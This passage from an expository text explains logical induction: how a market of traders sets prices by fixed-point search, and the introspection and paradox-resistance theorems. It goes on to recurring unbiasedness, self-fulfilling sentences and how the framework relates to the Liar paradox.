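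At a fixed point, there are three possibilities for each sentence φ:

- T orders no shares of φ, so it neither gains nor loses on φ.
- T buys shares of φ. The rule would then raise the price unless it was already $1. So T pays $1 for shares that can't be worth more than $1.
- T sells shares of φ. The rule would then lower the price unless it was already $0. So T receives nothing for shares on which it may have to pay out.

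If V(φ) is the price of φ, T(φ) is the number of shares ordered, and W(φ) is 1 or 0 depending on whether φ is true in the world W, then T's total gain in W is

the sum of T(φ) · (W(φ) − V(φ)) over the k sentences.

By the three cases, none of the terms is positive, so T makes no profit in W.

In the example, if the continuous trader in χ_n is the only trader in the market, the fixed point is 80 cents. At that price χ_n is false, but the trader holds no shares, so it gains nothing.

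If a second trader buys half a share of χ_n whatever the price, the two orders cancel when the first trader sells half a share, which happens at 80.5 cents. χ_n is again false, so the buyer has paid 40.25 cents for half a share that is worth nothing, and the first trader has gained the same amount by selling it. Their combined profit is zero, as the lemma requires.

If the second trader always sells half a share instead, the price is 79.5 cents and χ_n is true. The second trader receives 39.75 cents and owes 50 cents, so it loses 10.25 cents to the first trader.

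### Finding the prices by search

The fixed point may not be a fraction, so a program may be unable to write it down exactly. For example, if a trader orders 1/2 − v² shares of a sentence with price v, the only fixed point is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.7071. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the trader make a profit of at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Continuity also ensures that prices close enough to a fixed point leave almost no profit, and there are always fractions close enough.

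The program finds such prices by trying every list of fractions in turn. For each list, it works out what the trader would order, then calculates the trader's gain under all 2^k ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the k sentences. It accepts the first list for which the gain is never above 2^(−n), which is about 3 cents on day 5. A price of 70 cents would be acceptable for the trader that orders 1/2 − v² shares, since it would buy only a hundredth of a share and could gain at most 0.3 cents. The search is extremely slow, but the lemma guarantees that it ends.

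The limits for all the days add up to less than $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). A trader facing these prices can therefore never be more than $1 ahead in any world, so it doesn't exploit the market.

The program sets its price without finding out whether χ_n is true. To find out, it would have to calculate P_n(χ_n), the price it is trying to set, so it would have to run itself, and that run would have to do the same, without end. The search avoids this by checking the trader's gain both if χ_n is true and if it is false. One of these cases contradicts the price that the program eventually chooses, but including it does no harm.

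The search treats χ_n as a label and doesn't use its meaning. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same is true of the whole algorithm, which receives only information such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". The connection between χ_n and its price affects the market because traders can bet on it and because the deductive process eventually calculates P_n(χ_n) and lists either χ_n or its negation.

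If the continuous trader is alone in the market, the search may return a price very slightly below 80 cents instead of exactly 80 cents, and that small difference makes χ_n true instead of false.

### Combining all the traders

The search produces prices that one given trader can't exploit, but a logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader, the trading firm, and run the search against that.

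The algorithm first needs a list of the efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list. The kth trader doesn't start trading until day k, so the firm handles only n traders on day n.

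The firm can't simply add up the traders' orders, because one trader's growing losses could cancel out another's growing gains. So it gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any world that is possible that day. For example, if a trader has $2 left in some possible world and today's order would lose $6 there, the firm places at most a third of the order. If the trader's original orders would already have lost b dollars in some possible world, the trader stops trading for good. The algorithm uses the deductive process in this step, to determine which worlds are possible each day.

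The budget a good trader will need isn't known in advance, so the firm includes a version of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, all the versions together can never lose more than $2. On any given day, every sufficiently large budget leaves a trader's orders unchanged, so the firm can add up the versions with those budgets in one step.

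No efficient trader can exploit the market, so the prices form a logical inductor. If one could, its possible losses would be limited, so some version of it would have a budget large enough never to restrict it. That version's possible gains would grow without limit. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market too. But the search sets prices at which the firm can never be more than $1 ahead.

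Each day, the firm combines the traders' strategies into one formula, using the earlier prices and the sentences proved so far. This formula gives the firm's orders for any set of prices, so the program can write it down before the day's prices exist. The program then searches for prices at which those orders would make almost no profit.

### How biased traders lose their influence

The firm as a whole makes almost no profit, but individual traders within it can gain or lose, and their losses gradually reduce their effect on the prices. If the continuous trader and the steady buyer from the earlier market start with the same weight, and the deductive process settles each day's χ_n by the next day, the steady buyer loses about 40 cents a day. After three days, it has lost more than $1, and the version with a budget of $1 has stopped trading. After 25 days, it has lost about $10, and every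 version with a budget of up to $10 has stopped.

Each extra dollar of budget halves a version's weight, so the remaining versions have only about a thousandth of the steady buyer's original weight. The continuous trader still has its full weight because it has been gaining money. It now needs to sell only a tiny fraction of a share to balance the steady buyer's orders, and the price of χ_n has fallen from 80.5 cents to about 80.0005 cents.

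A steady seller would also lose influence, but more slowly. It loses only about 10 cents a day, so it loses a dollar, and with it half its weight, about every ten days. The steady buyer does so every two and a half days.

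## Learning what one currently believes: the introspection theorem

If the reasoner's price for φ_n is above 70 cents every day, the sentences "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" are all theorems, and the reasoner learns to believe them. But if the price is 75 cents on day 1,000, 30 cents on day 1,001 and 71 cents on day 1,002, the sentences are true on some days and false on others, perhaps with no simple pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in what they call the introspection theorem, that the reasoner still learns to tell the true sentences from the false ones, except when the price is very close to 70 cents.

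### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem is about sentences of the form "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", which place the reasoner's own price for φ_n on day n between two bounds. We can call such a sentence a self-report and write ψ_n for it. The sentences φ_n have to be efficiently computable, and the bounds have to be market-generable. We also choose a margin δ_n for each day, which can be any efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions that approaches 0. There are then positive errors ε_n, also approaching 0, such that on every day n:

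- If a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) ≤ a_n − δ_n or P_n(φ_n) ≥ b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

So if the price lies inside the bounds by more than the margin, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that it is inside them. If the price lies outside the bounds by at least the margin, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that it is not inside them.

For example, let the bounds be 60 and 80 cents, let the margin be 1/n, which is 2 cents on day 50, and let ε_50 be 0.03. The self-report "my price for φ_50 is between 60 and 80 cents" then costs more than 97 cents if φ_50 costs 70 cents, and less than 3 cents if φ_50 costs 50 cents. If φ_50 costs 61 cents, neither condition holds, so the theorem allows any price for the self-report, even though the self-report is true.

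By day 1,000 the margin is a tenth of a cent, so a price of 61 cents is now well inside the bounds. But a price of exactly 60 cents is in the gap every day, however small the margin gets.

The margin can shrink much faster than this. With δ_n = 2^(−n), it is less than a billionth of a dollar on day 30. The same market satisfies the theorem for every permitted choice of margin, but the errors ε_n depend on the choice. A smaller margin extends the guarantee to more prices, so the errors may take longer to become small, and the theorem doesn't limit how long. On early days ε_n can be greater than 1, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

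The same proof works for self-reports with only one bound, such as "P_n(φ_n) > a_n". Because the bounds can depend on market prices, a_n could be yesterday's price for the same sentence. The reasoner therefore learns to recognize, for example, whether it has just become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, if the change is larger than the margin.

### Who profits from a wrong self-report

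Suppose the reasoner keeps underrating true self-reports, so that on infinitely many days φ_n costs between 60 and 80 cents, and not close to either limit, but ψ_n costs less than 90 cents. A trader that sees φ_n at 70 cents today can tell that ψ_n is true and buy a share of it for, say, 40 cents.

As in the argument for provability induction, the profit on this purchase doesn't count until the deductive process settles the bet by proving what the reasoner's program outputs for φ_n on day n. That may happen long after day n. The trader has the price immediately, but having it doesn't rule out any worlds.

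The trader therefore has to limit its unsettled bets. Let v be the price of φ_n, let w be the price of ψ_n, and let H be the number of shares the trader holds in self-reports that it has not yet seen the deductive process settle. It can order

(1 − H) · Ind_δn(0.6 < v < 0.8) · Ind_0.05(w < 0.95)

shares of ψ_n. The middle factor is the smaller of two ramp indicators, one for v > 0.6 and one for v < 0.8. It is positive only if the self-report is true, so every share the trader buys will eventually pay $1. The last factor stops the trader from paying more than 95 cents, so it gains at least 5 cents on each share. The factor 1 − H keeps its unsettled holdings to at most one share, so it never has more than 95 cents at risk.

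When v is inside the bounds by the margin and w is below 90 cents, both indicators are 1, and the trader brings its unsettled holdings up to a full share. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market, so it happens on only finitely many. The same argument works if 90 cents is replaced by any other price below $1.

If the reasoner instead keeps overrating false self-reports, a trader can sell shares in them. The trader collects the price of each share and pays nothing out, because the deductive process eventually refutes each self-report.

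### The proof

The published proof uses a general result called affine provability induction instead of constructing these traders. This result extends provability induction from single shares to bundles. A bundle combines cash with shares of several sentences, in amounts that can depend continuously on market prices. If the bundles in a market-generable sequence stay bounded in total size and are each worth b dollars in every world consistent with Γ, then the price of the nth bundle on day n approaches b.

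For true self-reports, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the bundle

Ind_δn(a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n) · (1 − ψ_n).

Here 1 − ψ_n means $1 in cash minus one share of ψ_n. This combination is worth $1 if ψ_n is false and nothing if it is true. The indicator determines how much of it the bundle contains.

- If the price of φ_n is not between the bounds, the indicator is 0 and the bundle is empty.
- If the price is between the bounds, Γ proves ψ_n, so 1 − ψ_n is worth nothing in every world consistent with Γ.

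The bundle is worth nothing in either case. By affine provability induction, its price therefore approaches 0:

Ind_δn(a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n) · (1 − P_n(ψ_n)) → 0.

Let ε_n be the quantity on the left plus 1/n, where the 1/n only ensures that ε_n is positive. If the price of φ_n is inside the bounds by more than δ_n, the indicator is 1, so 1 − P_n(ψ_n) is less than ε_n, as the theorem requires.

For false self-reports, the bundle is

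(Ind_δn(P_n(φ_n) < a_n) + Ind_δn(P_n(φ_n) > b_n)) · ψ_n.

This bundle contains shares of ψ_n only when the price of φ_n is outside the bounds. Γ then refutes ψ_n, so the shares are worthless and the price of the bundle again approaches 0. This gives a second sequence of errors, and the larger of the two errors on each day can be used as ε_n in both halves of the theorem.

### Why the margin is necessary

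The proof needs the margin because trades must be continuous. A discontinuous trader could buy a full share of ψ_n as soon as the price of φ_n passed 60 cents. With a margin of 2 cents, the continuous trader can buy at most half a share when φ_n costs 61 cents, and at most a hundredth of a share at 60.02 cents. An order that small does little to correct the price of ψ_n.

The proof also shows how the guarantee weakens within the gap. If the price of φ_n is inside the bounds by only a fraction c of the margin, the indicator is c, so the error in the self-report is below ε_n/c instead of ε_n. Suppose ε_n is 0.01. At half the margin, the error is below 0.02, so a true self-report is still priced above 98 cents. At a hundredth of the margin, the error is only guaranteed to be below 1, so the self-report can have almost any price.

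No proof could remove the margin altogether, because the paradoxical sentences would then lead to a contradiction. Let χ_n be a sentence that Γ proves equivalent to the self-report σ_n, "P_n(χ_n) < 1/2". If the theorem held with a margin of 0, the price of σ_n would be within ε_n of $1 whenever σ_n was true, and within ε_n of $0 whenever it was false.

The two sentences are provably equivalent, so a share of χ_n minus a share of σ_n is worth nothing in any consistent world. By affine provability induction, the difference between their prices approaches 0. Consider a day late enough that this difference and ε_n are both below 10 cents:

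- If χ_n costs less than 50 cents, σ_n is true and costs more than 90 cents. Then χ_n must cost more than 80 cents.
- If χ_n costs 50 cents or more, σ_n is false and costs less than 10 cents. Then χ_n must cost less than 20 cents.

Both cases are impossible. The original contradiction assumed a perfectly coherent reasoner that was certain of its own probabilities, but here near-coherence and near-certainty are enough to produce one. A reasoner that is slightly unsure of everything still faces the contradiction if it can tell on every late day which side of 1/2 its price is on.

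A positive margin removes the contradiction, because the price of χ_n can then lie within δ_n of 1/2, where the theorem does not constrain the price of σ_n. The margin eventually makes no difference for sentences whose prices stay at least a fixed distance from the bounds.

### Quantities the reasoner is unsure about

A self-report answers a yes-or-no question about a price. We can also ask the reasoner to estimate the price itself, which requires a way to talk about unknown numbers and their expected values.

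Garrabrant and colleagues call a formula X(x) with one free variable a logically uncertain variable if Γ proves that exactly one number satisfies it. They mostly consider variables with values between 0 and 1. One example is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise", since Γ proves that exactly one number fits, even if nobody knows which. Another is the output of a slow program on input 7, if the program always outputs a number between 0 and 1. The price P_n(φ_n) is also a logically uncertain variable, because it is the output of the reasoner's program.

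These variables are the counterpart of random variables in probability theory. The usual way to find an expected value is to divide the possible values into small intervals, multiply a value from each interval by that interval's probability, and add up the results. This can go wrong for a reasoner that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to X being between 0.8 and 0.9, and also to X being between 0.9 and 1. If we use the lower end of each interval, these two intervals alone add 0.72 + 0.81 = 1.53 to the expected value, although X can't be more than 1.

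The definition they adopt instead comes from another standard formula, in which the expected value of a quantity V between 0 and 1 is the integral of Pr(V > x) from x = 0 to x = 1. The expectation of X on day n is the average price of n sentences:

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n − 1)/n")].

An average of prices is always between 0 and 1. Suppose that on day 10 the reasoner thinks X is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Of the ten sentences, it gives price 1 to "X > 0" and "X > 0.1", price 1/2 to the six from "X > 0.2" to "X > 0.7", and price 0 to the other two. The average price is (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5, which is the mean of 0.2 and 0.8.

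If the reasoner prices all n sentences correctly for a variable with a known value, the expectation is within 1/n of that value. The precision therefore improves by one step a day, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this rate a fairly arbitrary choice. As n grows, the expectation of any particular X converges to the average value of X over all worlds consistent with Γ, weighted by the limiting prices.

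Expectations also become linear. Suppose X_n, Y_n and Z_n are efficiently computable sequences of logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1, and Γ proves Z_n = a_n·X_n + b_n·Y_n for every n, where a_n and b_n are bounded and market-generable. Then

a_n·E_n(X_n) + b_n·E_n(Y_n) − E_n(Z_n) → 0.

For example, let X_n and Y_n be the outputs of two slow programs on input n, and let Z_n be their average. If the reasoner expects the outputs to be about 0.3 and 0.7, it learns to expect an average of about 0.5 before it can run either program. On a particular day, though, its expectation for Z_n may differ from the average of its expectations for X_n and Y_n.

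The proof treats the expectation E_n(X) as the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of n sentences. In any consistent world, this bundle pays the value of X to within 1/n. The bundle for a_n·X_n + b_n·Y_n − Z_n is therefore worth close to 0 in every consistent world, so its price approaches 0.

Probabilities are a special case of expectations. For any sentence φ, let 1(φ) be the variable that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between E_n(1(φ_n)) and P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

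### Estimating one's own probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues use expectations to state two more results about self-knowledge. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_n(φ_n)") → 0.

The first term is the price of φ_n on day n. The second is the reasoner's estimate of that price on the same day, which is the average price of n self-reports. Suppose φ_100 costs 37.2 cents on day 100. The self-reports are "P_100(φ_100) > 0", "P_100(φ_100) > 0.01" and so on up to 0.99. The first 38 are true and the rest are false. If the reasoner prices each true one at $1 and each false one at $0, its estimate is 38 cents.

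This result holds without a margin, even for prices near a threshold. If φ_100 costs exactly 37 cents, the reasoner might price the false self-report "P_100(φ_100) > 0.37" at 50 cents. But it makes up a hundredth of the average, so it shifts the estimate by only half a cent.

The proof compares P_n(φ_n) dollars in cash with the bundle of self-reports. Since Γ can calculate the price of φ_n, the bundle pays that amount to within 1/n in every consistent world, and their difference approaches 0. The cash meets the continuity requirement because its amount changes smoothly with the price of φ_n, whereas the truth value of "P_n(φ_n) < 1/2" jumps at 1/2. The result therefore holds for paradoxical sentences too, so the reasoner can estimate its price for χ_n very accurately without knowing which side of 1/2 the price is on.

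The corresponding result for expectations is that, for any efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables X_n between 0 and 1,

E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_n(X_n)") → 0.

Let X_n be the fraction of the first n inputs on which some slow program outputs 1. If on some late day the reasoner expects this fraction to be about 0.3, it also expects its own expectation to be about 0.3.

We can apply this result repeatedly, because the reasoner's expectation of X_n is itself a logically uncertain variable. The reasoner's expectation of its expectation of its expectation therefore also approaches E_n(X_n), and so on for any fixed number of levels. Hintikka's principle raised the question of where such a sequence should stop. For a logical inductor it doesn't have to stop, but the errors may take longer to disappear at each successive level.

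### How far this resembles introspection

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as having "introspective access" (their quotation marks) to their beliefs and expectations. The algorithm they construct sets the prices of φ_n and of the self-report ψ_n in the same search, rather than first setting the price of φ_n and then looking it up to report it. It treats both sentences as labels, without using their meanings.

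The reasoner has to learn from past results that ψ_n is about the price of φ_n. Suppose three traders bet on ψ_n, the claim that φ_n's price today is between 60 and 80 cents. One always buys ψ_n, one goes by yesterday's price for φ_(n−1), and one goes by today's price for φ_n. If the prices vary enough from day to day, the first two keep making mistakes. As the deductive process settles old self-reports, these two lose money and eventually most of their influence, and the price of ψ_n comes to follow the third trader.

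Epistemic logic usually adds a special symbol for "the agent believes that", and a logician can then adopt an axiom that the agent knows its own beliefs. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains, logical induction has no such symbol and instead relies on the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code. Sentences about the reasoner's beliefs are then ordinary sentences about a computation, and no axiom makes the reasoner right about them from the start.

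The reasoner can know its own beliefs better than it knows those of another program. Suppose another program also prices φ_n every day, and its price is above 70 cents on half of the days, in a pattern that looks random to every efficient method, including those that use the reasoner's own prices. The reasoner's price for "the other program's price is above 70 cents" then approaches 50 cents. If the reasoner's own prices follow an equally irregular pattern but stay well away from 70 cents, it learns to be right about them on nearly every day. The difference arises because the traders can use the reasoner's prices as soon as they exist, but would have to calculate the other program's prices themselves.

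This advantage covers what the reasoner believes but not why. A trader's formula can refer to prices, but not to the budgets and orders of other traders that produced them. *A Formal Approach* also describes a logical inductor's mechanism for updating its beliefs as not very transparent, and leaves open whether a more principled account is possible. The theorem therefore explains why self-reports become accurate, but it is not much of a model of how a person examines her own thoughts.

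The theorem also allows the reasoner to have beliefs that it doesn't yet know it has. Since a logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes, it could deny all its own beliefs for the first million days.

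## What happens to the price of a paradoxical sentence

The introspection theorem puts no constraint on a self-report when the price it describes is within the margin of a bound. The price of a paradoxical sentence has to end up in that gap, because on late days every other price leads to a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance:

Let p be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let χ_1, χ_2, χ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences such that Γ proves χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p) for every n. Then P_n(χ_n) approaches p as n grows.

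So if χ_n is true exactly when it costs less than 80 cents on day n, its price on day n approaches 80 cents.

### Why the price approaches the threshold

The argument that showed why introspection needs a margin also proves the theorem. If χ_n cost 70 cents on a late day, the reasoner would be nearly certain that χ_n was true and would have to price it at nearly $1. If it cost 90 cents, the reasoner would have to price it at nearly $0. The same argument works for 79 and 81 cents, and for any other price above or below 80 cents.

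The published proof is more direct. It takes the bundle from the proof of introspection and puts χ_n itself in place of the self-report, which gives, with a ramp of width 1/n,

Ind_1/n(P_n(χ_n) < p) · (1 − χ_n),

This bundle is worthless in every consistent world, because χ_n is true whenever the indicator is positive. Its price therefore approaches 0:

Ind_1/n(P_n(χ_n) < p) · (1 − P_n(χ_n)) → 0.

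If the price were below p by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, the indicator would eventually be 1 on those days. The other factor would be greater than 1 − p, so the product could not approach 0. The proof handles prices above p in the same way, using shares of χ_n scaled by Ind_1/n(P_n(χ_n) > p).

This argument proves more than the theorem states. It works for any efficiently computable sequence of positive widths δ_n, not just 1/n. Whenever the price is below p, the factor 1 − P_n(χ_n) is greater than 1 − p, which is 20 cents for p = 0.8, so the indicator must approach 0. Near the threshold, the indicator is the distance from the price to p divided by δ_n, so this ratio approaches 0.

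For example, with δ_n = 2^(−n), the price of χ_n on day n is within 2^(−n) dollars of 80 cents on all but finitely many days. If day 30 comes after those exceptions, the price that day differs from 80 cents by less than a billionth of a dollar.

### What a price of 80 cents means

Each χ_n has a definite truth value, which anyone with enough computing power can find after day n by running the reasoner's program. Once the deductive process has determined that value, the price of χ_n moves close to $0 or $1.

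On day n, the reasoner is nearly certain that its price for χ_n is between 79 and 81 cents. But its price for the sentence "my price for χ_n is below 80 cents" is about 80 cents, because that sentence is equivalent to χ_n.

The price can't approach 80 cents from one side only. If it stayed below 80 cents from some day on, every later χ_n would be a theorem, and by provability induction the price would approach $1. If it stayed at 80 cents or above, Γ would refute every later χ_n, and the price would approach $0. The same argument applies to the even-numbered days, the perfect squares, or any other infinite set of days that an efficient program can recognize.

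The figure of 80% comes from the point at which traders break even. A trader who buys a share of χ_n every day at about 80 cents gains about 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents when it is false, so it breaks even if four out of five sentences are true. If the sentences seemed true more often, traders would buy, and if they seemed true less often, traders would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that, under any efficient inspection, the price must look 80% likely to be below the threshold and 20% likely to be above it.

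"Logical Induction" gives the example of a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become very confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, so you should lower it. If you become fairly confident that the claim is false, your probability is below 80%, so you should raise it. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability moves back and forth, closer and closer to 80%, until you can't tell what the scanner will show.

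A logical inductor's price doesn't have to move back and forth like this within a day, because the inductor searches directly for prices at which the traders make almost no profit. But the uncertainty is the same as in the illustration, and it is resolved in the same way, by looking at the reading after 10 a.m.

### How often the sentences are true

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem, recurring unbiasedness, about how prices compare with the truth over many days. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which Γ proves or refutes. Choose a weight w_n between 0 and 1 for each day, so that the weights are market-generable and their sum is infinite. Write t_n = 1 if φ_n is true and t_n = 0 if it is false. Then the weighted average error up to day n,

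[w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n),

has 0 as a limit point. This means that it comes as close to 0 as we like on infinitely many days. If it converges at all, it converges to 0.

If every weight is 1, this is the average price minus the fraction of the first n sentences that are true. The average price of the paradoxical sentences approaches 80 cents, so 80% is a limit point of the fraction of them that are true. But the theorem doesn't imply that the fraction converges to 80%. For instance, it allows χ_n to be true for every n from 1,001 to 10,000, which would bring the fraction to at least 90%, as long as the fraction later returns to near 80%.

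The guarantee has this form because a trader exploits the market only if its gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. Leaving aside the wait for proofs, a trader who buys one share a day has gained, after n days, n times the difference between the fraction of true sentences and the average price. If this difference stayed above one percentage point forever, the trader's gains would grow without limit. If the difference keeps swinging between plus ten and minus ten points, the trader's losses also grow without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

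Good reasoners can't always avoid such swings. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain extremely distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the cluster of 10,000 is then false, that share falls to 10% or less.

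Another theorem shows that the fraction of checked sentences that are true does converge to 80% if we check χ_n only on days that are far enough apart. For the reasoner to get feedback in time, a program must be able to work out whether each checked sentence was true in a number of steps proportional to the number of the next checked day. Because the reasoner's program is so slow, the checked days have to be extremely far apart.

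Recurring unbiasedness also limits a trader's ability to pick out the true sentences. Suppose a trader uses Ind_δn(P_n(χ_n) < 0.8) as its weight for day n. Every sentence with a positive weight then costs less than 80 cents and is therefore true, so the weighted average error is always below −0.2 and can't have 0 as a limit point. The theorem rules this out when the weights have an infinite sum, so their sum must be finite. A trader who buys shares in these amounts, for any efficiently computable widths δ_n, therefore buys only a finite number of shares in total, even if it trades forever.

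But an observer who can sort the days sharply, with no ramp, finds that all the sentences priced below 80 cents were true and all the others were false, so the prices look badly calibrated. Forecasters have the same problem if it rains exactly when they give rain a low probability. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) replaces sharp sorting with a continuous score, which combines the days when the forecast was close to a given number and then compares that number with the frequency of rain. A forecaster can do well on this score without randomness, and the proof again uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to find the forecasts. The alternative is to randomize the forecasts, and according to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Kakade and Foster noticed that some calibration results need very little randomization.

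Garrabrant suggests that an algorithm can use a paradoxical sentence to make pseudo-random choices. In the talk *What would I do?*, he describes an algorithm that goes left if its predicted probability of going left is below p, and otherwise goes right. "The algorithm goes left on day n" is then a paradoxical sentence, and its price approaches p. He adds in a comment that the algorithm may go left many times in a row, so its choices, though unpredictable, don't behave like independent coin flips.

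Paradoxical sentences are unpredictable only to the reasoner whose prices they refer to. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes one logical inductor that prices a sequence of sentences near 50 cents and another that prices the same sentences near $1 if they are true and near $0 if they are false. If the sentences are paradoxical for the first reasoner, the second could do this by running the first one's program before setting its own prices, because the logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long a reasoner can take.

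The post then shows that averaging the two sets of prices produces a market that traders can exploit. True sentences cost about 75 cents and false ones about 25 cents, so a trader can buy the sentences priced near 75 cents, sell those priced near 25 cents, and gain about 25 cents on each trade.

### Quantities that depend smoothly on their own estimate

The truth value of χ_n jumps as its price crosses the threshold. Without such a jump, self-reference may leave nothing to be uncertain about. Let X_n be a logically uncertain variable that Γ proves to equal one minus the reasoner's own expectation of it:

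X_n = 1 − E_n(X_n).

If the reasoner expected X_n to be 0.3, X_n would be 0.7, and a trader could pay 30 cents for a bundle of shares worth about 70 cents. A bundle that pays X_n, plus E_n(X_n) dollars in cash, minus $1, is worth nothing in every consistent world. By the version of affine provability induction for expectations, its price, 2E_n(X_n) − 1, approaches 0, so E_n(X_n) approaches 1/2.

X_n then approaches 1/2 as well, so the reasoner's estimate becomes accurate. For example, an estimate of 0.5003 makes X_n equal to 0.4997, an error of 0.0006. By contrast, a price of 80 cents for χ_n is always wrong by about 20 or 80 cents, because χ_n is either true or false.

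Smoothing the jump turns one case into the other. Let Y_n be 1 if the reasoner's expectation E_n(Y_n) is below 0.79, 0 if it is above 0.81, and (0.81 − E_n(Y_n))/0.02 in between. The only value that equals its own estimate is 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794, so both Y_n and the reasoner's expectation of it approach this number. Narrowing the interval around 0.8 moves the fixed point towards 0.8. For χ_n the interval has zero width, and no price equals the payoff it produces.

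### Sentences that make themselves true

Suppose Alice, whose boss would promote her only if she lacked confidence, had the opposite kind of boss, who promotes her if and only if she thinks she will probably get the promotion. Now she can be right whether she is confident or not. The corresponding sentence θ_n satisfies

Γ proves: θ_n ↔ P_n(θ_n) > 1/2.

If θ_n costs clearly more than 50 cents on a late day, the reasoner is nearly certain that it does, so θ_n must cost nearly $1. If it costs clearly less than 50 cents, it must cost nearly $0. So prices such as 20 or 70 cents can occur on only finitely many days, which leaves prices near $0, 50 cents and $1. If the price stayed near 50 cents, θ_n would be true on some days and false on others, in a way that traders couldn't predict, just as with χ_n.

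*Logical inductors in multistable situations*, a question and answer on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the criterion selects one of these values. The question compares such sentences to "this statement is true" and points out that the usual proof, showing that a trader could exploit any other value, doesn't work when several values are safe from exploitation. According to the answer, different logical inductors give different probabilities, and the criterion doesn't require any particular one. An algorithm such as the one Garrabrant and colleagues construct does give definite prices, which approach fixed points, but which fixed points they approach depends on how the algorithm weights the traders.

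A market with a single trader shows why all three prices are acceptable. Let v be the price of θ_n in dollars, and let the trader order (v − 0.5)/0.01 shares, limited to between −1 (selling one share) and 1 (buying one). At $0.50, it orders nothing. At $1, it buys a share that can't be worth more than $1, and at $0, it sells a share for nothing. The trader can't gain at any of these prices, so the search accepts whichever it tries first.

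Some fixed points may attract the price more strongly than others. The fixed point at 1/2 looks unstable, since at 51 cents the trader buys and pushes the price up. But the search for a fixed point doesn't follow the trader's orders from one price to the next, so this instability doesn't rule out 1/2.

The criterion doesn't require the price to converge. If θ_n cost almost nothing on even-numbered days and almost a dollar on odd-numbered days, the prices would be accurate on both, and no trader could profit from the alternation. In the extreme case, where Γ proves that a variable equals the reasoner's own expectation of it, every number between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

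Logical induction therefore gives a definite answer when a belief undermines itself, but not always when it supports itself. It also doesn't account for preferences. Alice would rather be confident and promoted than doubtful and passed over, but both beliefs would be accurate, and the criterion only requires that traders can't exploit them.

### Does this avoid the Liar?

One could object that logical induction avoids the Liar paradox instead of resolving it. The Liar contains the word "true", whereas χ_n refers only to a program's output, so χ_n was never contradictory.

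A real truth predicate leads to paradox even without assumptions about belief. Allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false is a possible response to "this sentence is false", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains why it doesn't work for "this sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says. The price of χ_n doesn't affect this problem, so the objection is correct that paradox resistance is not a theory of truth.

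But the theorem still solves a problem that a reasoner in arithmetic faces, because the reasoner needs some degree of belief in χ_n. The language of Peano arithmetic contains χ_n, but it contains no real Liar sentence because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

If we add a truth predicate T to a logical inductor's language and adopt all of Schema T, the theory Γ becomes inconsistent, and the framework assumes a consistent theory. If we adopt the schema only for sentences that don't contain T, Γ stays consistent but neither proves nor refutes the Liar sentence λ. The limiting price of λ is then strictly between 0 and 1, as for every undecided sentence, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine its exact value.

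Other theories do assign the Liar a particular probability. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) builds on Gupta and Belnap's revision theory, which starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses it to evaluate every sentence, takes the results as the next guess, and repeats. The Liar switches between true and false at each step. The paper bases a sentence's probability on how often the sentence comes out true in these sequences of guesses, which continue beyond all the finite steps.

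One desired property is that the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. This alone fixes the Liar's probability, x. The probability that the Liar is true must also be x, but the Liar is equivalent to its own untruth, so x = 1 − x and x is 1/2. The equation is the same as for X_n, but the Liar's probability stays at 1/2, whereas a logical inductor eventually finds out whether each χ_n is true.

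### Attempts at a harder sentence

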